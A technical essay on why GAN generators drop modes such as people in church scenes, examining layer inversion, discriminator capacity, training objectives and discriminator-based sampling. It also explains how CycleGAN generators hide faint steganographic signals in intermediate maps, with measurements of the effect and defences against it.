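| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 | – |

The Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD) applies the FID formula to the means and covariances of each class's pixel counts instead of to Inception features. The last row of the table shows how much two samples differ by chance, and even StyleGAN's gap is larger than chance would explain.

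The separate class counts are more informative than the total. FSD squares each difference in the means, so common objects dominate the total. If beds cover 20 per cent of the pixels in real images but 16 per cent in generated ones, the squared difference is 4² = 16. If people cover 1 per cent in real images and the generator draws none, the squared difference is only 1.

The counts also can't show whether the generator omitted a person or drew one badly. If it produced a person-shaped smear, the segmentation network might not label the smear as a person, and the counts would be the same as if the generator had left the person out.

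### Reconstructing one photograph

For the second comparison, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people or other objects the generator leaves out, and looked for the closest image the generator could produce. The obvious method is to search for the latent vector z whose image G(z) differs least from the photograph. This works for a five-layer DCGAN, but in a 15-layer Progressive GAN the search gets stuck. A reconstruction with no person in it is then impossible to interpret, because the generator may be unable to produce one or the search may have failed to find the right z.

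Layer inversion solves an easier problem than inverting the whole generator. It splits the generator at a middle layer, so that G(z) = f(h(z)), and searches for a state r of that layer instead of a latent vector z. Since f can make every image that G can, anything f cannot make is also impossible for G.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose h(z) = 2 + z² and f(r) = r², so the whole generator is G(z) = f(h(z)). Then f can output any number from 0 upwards, but G can output only numbers from 4 upwards. Neither can output −1, but f can output 1 and G cannot, so a successful reconstruction through f does not show that the whole generator can produce the same output.

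The search has three steps:

1. Train a small network for each layer to recover the layer's input from its output, using generated images for which both are known. Chain these networks together and train the chain further, so that it can guess a latent vector z₀ for any photograph x.
2. Run the generator from z₀, adding an adjustable correction δ_i at each early layer.
3. Adjust the corrections to minimise

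$$\ell\bigl(x, f(r)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where ℓ measures the difference between the two images and the second term keeps r close to states that the early layers normally produce.

Bau and colleagues tested the search on 100 generated images, for which a perfect reconstruction exists. The chained networks alone recovered the fourth layer's state with a correlation of 95.5 per cent, but the reconstructed images still differed noticeably from the originals. Searching over z from that starting point helped only slightly. The full method achieved a correlation above 99 per cent.

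In the reconstructed church photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely, rather than drawing them badly. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Bau and colleagues conclude that a large difference between photograph and reconstruction is unlikely to be caused by the search. The check supports this for images the generator ordinarily makes, but a photograph of a crowded churchyard isn't one of them. The networks that estimate z₀ were trained only on generated images, so their estimate may be poor for such a photograph, and the penalty on the corrections then keeps the search near that poor estimate. A state that produces a person might exist further away, so a failed reconstruction shows only that the search found none close to the generator's normal states. The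 conclusion would be safer if the search also failed from many starting points with a weaker penalty.

### Whether the generator is too small

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Bau and colleagues point out that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator leaves out people rather than fountains. They do not establish why.

One possible reason a generator leaves out people is its limited capacity. People vary in posture and clothing, so a network with too few weights might match the photographs better by using its weights for buildings. Layer inversion can't test this explanation, because it examines only one set of trained weights, and the same network with different weights might have drawn people.

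Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, provide evidence that limited capacity is not always why a generator leaves things out. They trained GANs on 12,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a fixed latent vector for each image and the usual non-saturating loss. They then measured the average difference per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, between each training image and the nearest generated one. With batches of 3,200 images, the difference was 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.6 for faces. With batches of 50, which make each update noisier, it was 29.5 and 32.6. The same networks and loss could therefore cover nearly all the training images when training involved little randomness.

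However, the generator achieved this by memorising the photographs. The measure also treats originality as a failure, because a generator could draw a new dog for every dog in the data and its drawings would still be far from the photographs. When Yazici and colleagues added noise to the latent vectors, the distance for CIFAR-10 rose to 32.2 even with the large batches. The 12,800 tiny images are also much easier to memorise than the church photographs, which are larger and far more numerous.

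A more direct test would train the church generator without a discriminator. Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017) developed a way to do this in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks*, to separate the network's contribution from that of adversarial training. Their generators still produced appealing images. If a church generator trained this way produced images of people, its size could not be the reason they were missing before.

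### Whether the discriminator can detect the gap

If the discriminator can't detect that people are missing, it can't push the generator to draw them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that any discriminator of limited size has a blind spot of this general kind. Take a random sample of m real images and a generator that produces only those. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over the sample differs from the average over all real images by roughly 1/√m. A discriminator with p parameters can take only so many meaningfully different forms, so a large enough sample makes the difference small for all of them at once. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a sample of

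$$m \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

images is enough to keep every such discriminator's advantage below ε. Giving the discriminator more training photographs doesn't help, because its size is the limit.

The theorem doesn't explain the missing people, though. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, m is about 100 million, far more than the number of church photographs. Smaller sets might also escape detection, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The sample in the proof is also random, so if a tenth of real church photographs show people outside, about a tenth of the sample will too. The proof is about a shortage of different images, which can occur without a whole class being lost.

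Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to look for a shortage of distinct images. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because they form 253 pairs. Likewise, if a generator can make N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them for duplicates. For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 contained near-duplicates at least half the time, which suggests that it could make fewer than 400² = 160,000 different faces, compared with more than 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so memorisation was not the cause.

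Arora and Zhang then varied the discriminator's size and held the other settings fixed. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but they changed only the discriminator, and this changed what the generator produced.

Giving the discriminator more information can have a similar effect. In *PacGAN* (2017), the discriminator judges several images together, which makes repetition easier to detect. On StackedMNIST, a test set with 1,000 combinations of digits, the generator produced all 1,000 in every trial. The paper also cites a report that an ordinary GAN can do this if its discriminator is large enough. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that, in principle, a discriminator designed for a particular family of generators can detect the missing modes. But according to Huang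 and colleagues, the batch statistic in a small Progressive GAN raised the number of combinations produced only from 857 to 881.

### The objective and the history of training

The training objective is a third possible cause. Li and Malik (2018) summarise the usual argument in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*. With an ideal discriminator, the non-saturating loss minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p_g ‖ p_data), minus a bounded quantity. This divergence penalises implausible images heavily and omissions lightly. Suppose a tenth of real church images contain people, and the generator reproduces only the distribution of the other nine tenths, without error. The reverse divergence is then log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while the forward divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), is infinite.

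Li and Malik also explain why this argument is shaky. Training uses a finite set of photographs in place of the true distribution. The reverse divergence measured against that set is infinite or undefined for any generator that makes a new image, so training can't be minimising it. Yazici and colleagues further weaken the argument, because they found that the same loss allowed almost complete coverage.

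R3GAN provides better evidence that the loss matters. With the same networks and penalties, a generator trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations, and one trained with the relativistic loss produced all of them. Huang and colleagues explain this by the number of boundaries the discriminator needs. With the ordinary loss, one boundary may separate all real images from all generated ones, and the generator can move its images just past that boundary even if they all show the same few digits. The relativistic loss compares each generated image with a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. Both networks train on this loss, so the result can't be credited to either alone.

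Earlier stages of training can also limit what a generator produces. *Generator Reversal* (2017) describes GANs trained first on the digits 6 to 9 and then on all ten. An ordinary GAN trained this way recovered, but never reached the inception score of one trained on all ten digits from the start. The final data, networks and loss were the same, so the difference came from the order of training.

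There may be a simpler obstacle that none of these experiments tests. The generator receives corrections only for images it already makes. Even if the discriminator scored every photograph with people near 1, the generator would learn to add people only if a small change towards a person raised the score of an empty churchyard. An early change might be a faint smudge on the grass, which probably looks less real than plain grass. An experimenter could check by gradually blending a person into generated churches and recording the discriminator's score at each stage. If the score dips before it rises, small training steps would tend to remove the smudge.

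No one in these studies restored the missing people to a church generator, so the cause of their absence is still unknown. Researchers are still working on mode dropping. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) proposes another remedy and distinguishes recall, which measures whether generated images reach the real ones, from coverage, which measures how evenly they do so. A generator can have good recall while many latent vectors produce nearly the same picture.

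### Using the discriminator as a filter

A trained discriminator may still contain information that would improve the generator's images. Azadi and colleagues used it to decide which generated images to keep. For an ideal discriminator with raw score s,

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = e^{s(x)},$$

so the score reveals how much too rare or too common an image is. Their method, discriminator rejection sampling, keeps each image with probability e^(s − s_max), where s_max is the highest score any image receives.

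Suppose half of real church images show day and half show night, while 90 per cent of generated ones show day. The ratio of the real share to the generated share is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. Dividing both by the larger ratio, 5, gives acceptance rates of 11 and 100 per cent. Out of 1,000 generated images, the filter keeps 100 of the 900 day scenes and all 100 night scenes, which restores the even split. A simple cut-off at D = ½ would discard every day scene, because their D is 0.36.

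Real discriminators are imperfect, and the exact rule rejects almost every image. In one test, 98.9 per cent of images had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore shift the scores to keep more images, which makes the rule inexact. On ImageNet, filtering lowered the FID of their best generator from 14.79 to 13.57 and raised its inception score from 62.4 to 76.1.

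These gains show that a discriminator can contain information that the generator's output doesn't reflect, but not that this information was available during the generator's training, because the method continues to train the discriminator after the generator is frozen. Similar filtering doesn't always help. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) reports that it did not improve the trade-off between quality and diversity in generated text.

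### Searching the latent space with the discriminator

Rejection wastes most of the images it generates. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, use the discriminator to search for good latent vectors instead. An energy-based model gives each image an energy E, with probability proportional to e^(−E), so low energy means high probability. Che and colleagues treat the two networks together as one such model:

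$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_g(x)\,e^{s(x)}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With an ideal discriminator, e^s is p_data/p_g, so p\* equals p_data. Nobody can compute p_g(x) for an image, but the same model has a simple form in latent space:

$$E(z) = -\log p(z) - s\bigl(G(z)\bigr).$$

The first term favours ordinary latent vectors and the second favours images that the discriminator scores highly. The program starts from a random z and repeats the step

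$$z \leftarrow z - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla E(z) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,n ,$$

where ε is a small step size and n is fresh random noise. The gradient passes back through the discriminator and the generator, as in training, but it changes z and leaves the weights alone.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FID of an existing GAN from 21.7 to 15.42 and raised its inception score from 8.22 to 9.09. A simpler test, on points in 25 clusters on a plane, shows what it can't do. A cluster counts as reached if at least one generated point falls close to it.

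| Method | Clusters reached, of 25 | Points close to a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 24.8 | 70% |
| Rejection sampling | 24.8 | 90% |
| Search in latent space | 24.8 | 98% |

(The first two rows match the averages that Azadi and colleagues had published for a different type of GAN, so the three rows may not come from the same generator.) Both methods removed bad points, but neither reached more clusters. Che and colleagues explain that this is because p\* is zero wherever p_g(x) is zero. They add a little noise to the generator's output, which can help with images that are slightly off but can't supply a missing person. The discriminator can make people more common if the generator draws them too rarely, but not if the generator never draws them.

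*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) tries to overcome this limit by using the discriminator's gradient to modify the generated samples. Diffusion models can use a similar correction, such as Discriminator Guidance, cited in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), in which a discriminator's gradient adjusts the model's estimate during sampling. These methods take extra computing time, and *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) notes that many of the GAN versions are inefficient when time is limited.

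### When the discriminator helps to choose the picture

With any of these methods, the discriminator helps cause the final image. Replacing it with another discriminator, while keeping the same generator and random draws, could change the image the user receives. In rejection sampling, the generator still produces every pixel, but the discriminator determines which image is kept.

Filtering complicates component attribution. Suppose the church with a door halfway up its tower passed the filter, and an experimenter then ablates the door units. The altered church gets a different score and may fail, in which case the user receives another church. The experimenter has to hold z fixed and bypass the filter to find out how the generator drew the door, but has to keep the filter in place to find out why the user received that church.

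The filter can also make an object rarer. Suppose a generator draws people in 100 of 10,000 churches, and the discriminator accepts 5 per cent of those images but 20 per cent of the others. The user receives 5 churches with people and 1,980 without, so the share with people falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Comparing that share before and after the filter would show how much of the shortage comes from the discriminator's selection and how much from the generator.

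## Maps that carry a hidden copy of the photograph

A single generator produces each image, even when a discriminator filters the results. CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another, feeds the output of one generator into a second. Some of what the first generator produces has a visible effect only in the second one's output. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that maps generated from aerial photographs contained a nearly invisible signal that the second generator used to rebuild the photographs.

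### Two generators and a round trip

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which is designed for tasks without matched pairs of images. It needs a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, but not information about which map belongs to which photograph. One generator, M, turns photographs into maps, and another, P, turns maps into photographs. Each generator has its own discriminator, one for maps and one for photographs.

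With only the discriminators to train it, M could turn a photograph of a harbour into a realistic map of a suburb. That map would score well, because the discriminator receives the map without the photograph. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it and then translating it back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \underset{\text{photographs } x}{\text{average}} \lVert P(M(x)) - x \rVert_1 \;+\; \underset{\text{maps } y}{\text{average}} \lVert M(P(y)) - y \rVert_1 .$$

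The double bars stand for the absolute differences between pixels. The generators' total loss is the two adversarial losses plus λ times this one, with λ = 10. This term is meant to make M draw the harbour as a harbour, on the assumption that P could not restore it otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues point out that this amounts to training two autoencoders, except that the intermediate form of a photograph has to look like a map. The loss requires the map to contain enough information to restore the photograph, but that information need not be visible to people.

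### Dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph it had not trained on. One white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map it generated showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared when it reconstructed the photograph from the map. Missing details reappeared in this way with nearly every photograph, and with other collections of images.

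P receives only the map, so the map must encode the positions of the dots. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the generated map, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this texture.

They then added random noise n to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

$$V = \text{average}\; \lVert P(M(x) + n) - P(M(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

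The change nearly reached its maximum with noise that had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had far less effect. P therefore relies heavily on faint differences between neighbouring pixels. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

V compares one reconstruction with another, so it would also be high for a generator that was merely unstable. A test with trees gives better evidence that the signal carries particular content. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in one photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, P produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. Adding one of the changes to the map of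 a different place didn't reliably produce a tree, so the effect depended on the surroundings, as it did with the door units in a church generator.

In a further test, the researchers chose a target photograph and an unrelated map, then adjusted the map's pixels until P produced the target. For almost any map, a change too faint to see was enough. The change needed became smaller as training went on, so P was becoming more sensitive. However, this search may find patterns that M never draws, so the dots and the trees are better evidence of M's own signal.

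### A faint signal satisfies both losses

A small example shows how such a signal could work. Suppose the roof has white pixels, with x = 1, and black ones, with x = 0, while real maps show all roofs as a grey of 0.5. If M outputs 0.5 everywhere, P cannot know where the dots were. But the two generators could instead compute

$$M(x) = 0.5 + 0.01x, \qquad P(m) = 100\,(m - 0.5).$$

The map is then 0.50 at the dots and 0.51 elsewhere, and the reconstruction is exact. Noise of 0.01 in the map changes the reconstruction by 1, the full difference between black and white. If training doubled the factor of 100, a change of only 0.005 in the map would have the same effect, which fits the growing sensitivity that Chu and colleagues observed.

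The signal also lowers the total loss. Suppose that, without it, the missing details would cause an average error of 0.1 per pixel, which adds 1 to the loss when λ = 10. Zhu and colleagues also train each generator to lower an adversarial loss, (D − 1)², where D is the discriminator's score. If the signal removed the error but reduced D from 0.5 to 0.4, the adversarial loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.36, and the total loss would fall by 0.89.

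The correction that leads M to draw the signal comes through P. For the round trip that starts from a photograph, with m = M(x) and θ for M's weights, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \left( \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{adv}}}{\partial m} + \lambda\, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{cyc}}}{\partial m} \right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta} .$$

An ordinary generator receives only the first term in the brackets, which comes from the discriminator. The second term comes from P and depends directly on the photograph, so photographs also influence the generator without going through the discriminator.

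The discriminator could in principle detect and penalise the signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that this is hard because the discriminator never receives a real map and a generated map of the same place. The signal is also faint, and discriminators tend to give poor corrections for weak frequencies. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 networks designed to hide one image inside another, most of which put the hidden image mainly in the middle and high frequencies.

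The conflict would remain even with a perfect discriminator. Chu and colleagues note that many photographs, differing in roof colour or the position of trees, correspond to the same map. M and P therefore cannot produce perfectly realistic maps and also restore every photograph exactly. The signal is a compromise between these two requirements and can arise without any network malfunctioning.

By this reasoning, there should be little need for a hidden signal when neither collection is more detailed than the other. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this by translating pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another performing the same actions. The reconstructions were still sensitive to noise, which they took as a sign of hidden information. This is weaker evidence than the dots on the roof, because an unstable generator would also be sensitive to noise. But when they trained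 the networks to withstand noise, the squared error of the translation itself fell from 32.5 to 22.2, so something about the original training had been making the translation worse.

### What the first generator cannot show

An experimenter with access only to M could find the signal by amplifying the contrast, and could use ablation to identify the units that draw it. But ablating units that drew only the signal would leave the visible map almost unchanged, so the experimenter might reasonably conclude that they produce a harmless flaw. The experimenter could attribute this flaw to transposed convolution, which CycleGAN's generators use to enlarge their grids and which often leaves faint patterns.

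Comparing the maps of two photographs that differ by one tree would show that the pattern carries information about the photograph, but not that another network uses it. To test that, the experimenter has to alter the map and run P. The result may also hold only for this P. If a P from a separate training run failed to restore the dots from the same map, the code would be specific to the two generators that trained together.

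Suppose a CycleGAN uses one generator to turn photographs of churches into line drawings and another to turn the drawings back into photographs. A drawing might show a plain tower, while the reconstructed photograph has a door halfway up it. Ablating units in the second generator could identify the ones that draw the door. But faint marks in the drawing would determine the door's position, so the explanation would also have to include the units in the first generator that made those marks.

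An ordinary GAN has no second generator, and its training does not reward a picture for preserving information about z. A faint grid in its images is therefore not evidence of a hidden code, but it could still affect the discriminator. If a pattern raised the discriminator's score without making the picture look more realistic, training would favour it, and nobody could discover why from the generator alone. Chu and colleagues recommend caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, including in GANs.

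### Attempts to remove the signal

Chu and colleagues hoped that blocking the signal would force the generators to learn more meaningful translations. Bashkirova and colleagues tried two ways to block it. The first adds noise to the map before P receives it during training, which makes a faint signal unreliable. The second adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the reconstruction.

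To estimate how much P relied on hidden information, the researchers replaced every colour in the map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes small deviations such as 0.51 instead of 0.50. They then measured how much P's error increased and called this increase "reconstruction honesty". Lower values are better. The table also gives the IoU, which measures how well the generated labels or maps overlap with the correct ones. The street scenes come from a video game and are translated into pictures that label each object by colour.

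| Training method | Honesty, street scenes | IoU, street scenes | Honesty, aerial photographs | IoU, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.157 | 21.8 | 0.175 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 0.167 | 12.3 | 0.187 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 0.169 | 7.5 | 0.184 |

Both methods reduced the reliance on hidden information much more than they improved the translations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the modified versions gave less weight to the cycle-consistency loss, and that alone reduces the reward for a hidden signal. With the guess discriminator, the weights for aerial photographs fell from 10 and 10 to 1 and 2. The noise version for aerial photographs kept the original weights, so its improvement from 21.8 to 12.3 is the best evidence that a defence worked.

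*Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) places a denoising network between the generators. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compares this with adding noise and with a filter that removes the highest 50 per cent of frequencies. Its CycleGAN turned masks, drawings that mark the positions of cell nuclei, into microscope images. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator restored the whole mask almost perfectly.

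Such errors matter because researchers use these images to train other software. Utz and colleagues trained a network to find nuclei, using generated images as input and their reconstructed masks as the correct answers. They tested it on real images and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found. With a strict standard for matching outlines, the filter raised F1 from 43.3 to 67.4 per cent on the more varied of two datasets. The denoiser reached 62.4 per cent, and adding noise gave 44.5 per cent, with large differences between runs.

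The filter made the generated pairs more consistent, which the nucleus-finding network needed, but it did not make the translation faithful to its input. The first generator still left some of the original mask's nuclei out of the images, and now those nuclei were missing from the reconstructed masks too.

Other changes to the intermediate image may leave the hidden signal intact. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flipping, rotating or recolouring images during training did not stop the hiding. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lacked fine detail. A mirrored signal still contains the same information, and noise strong enough to destroy a signal can also destroy real texture.

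Another approach gives the information a separate route. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map to hold whatever the visible map leaves out. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does something similar inside the networks, using a learned mask to separate features that have a counterpart in the other kind of image from those that don't. Place names, for example, appear on maps but not in aerial photographs. When a map is turned into a photograph and back into a map, the place names bypass the photograph, and added noise disrupts any copy hidden in its pixels. The method is also meant to stop the generator from inventing place names when it makes a map from a real photograph.

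*An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) calls the original design the most common choice for adapting images from one domain to another, but notes that a newer method without the round trip often invents less content. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the hidden signal as collusion between networks. Training two generators to lower the same loss is enough to explain the signal, so "collusion" need not imply intention.

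*L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) changed the cycle-consistency loss to put more pressure on small errors. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the new loss has a larger gradient than the usual one for errors between about 0.01 and 0.21. The mean squared error against real MR scans fell by 20.7 per cent on nine test images, so the translation seems to have improved. But the new loss may also push the first generator harder to preserve small details invisibly in the synthetic MR images. Adding faint noise to those images and translating them back would show whether the generator hides details this way.
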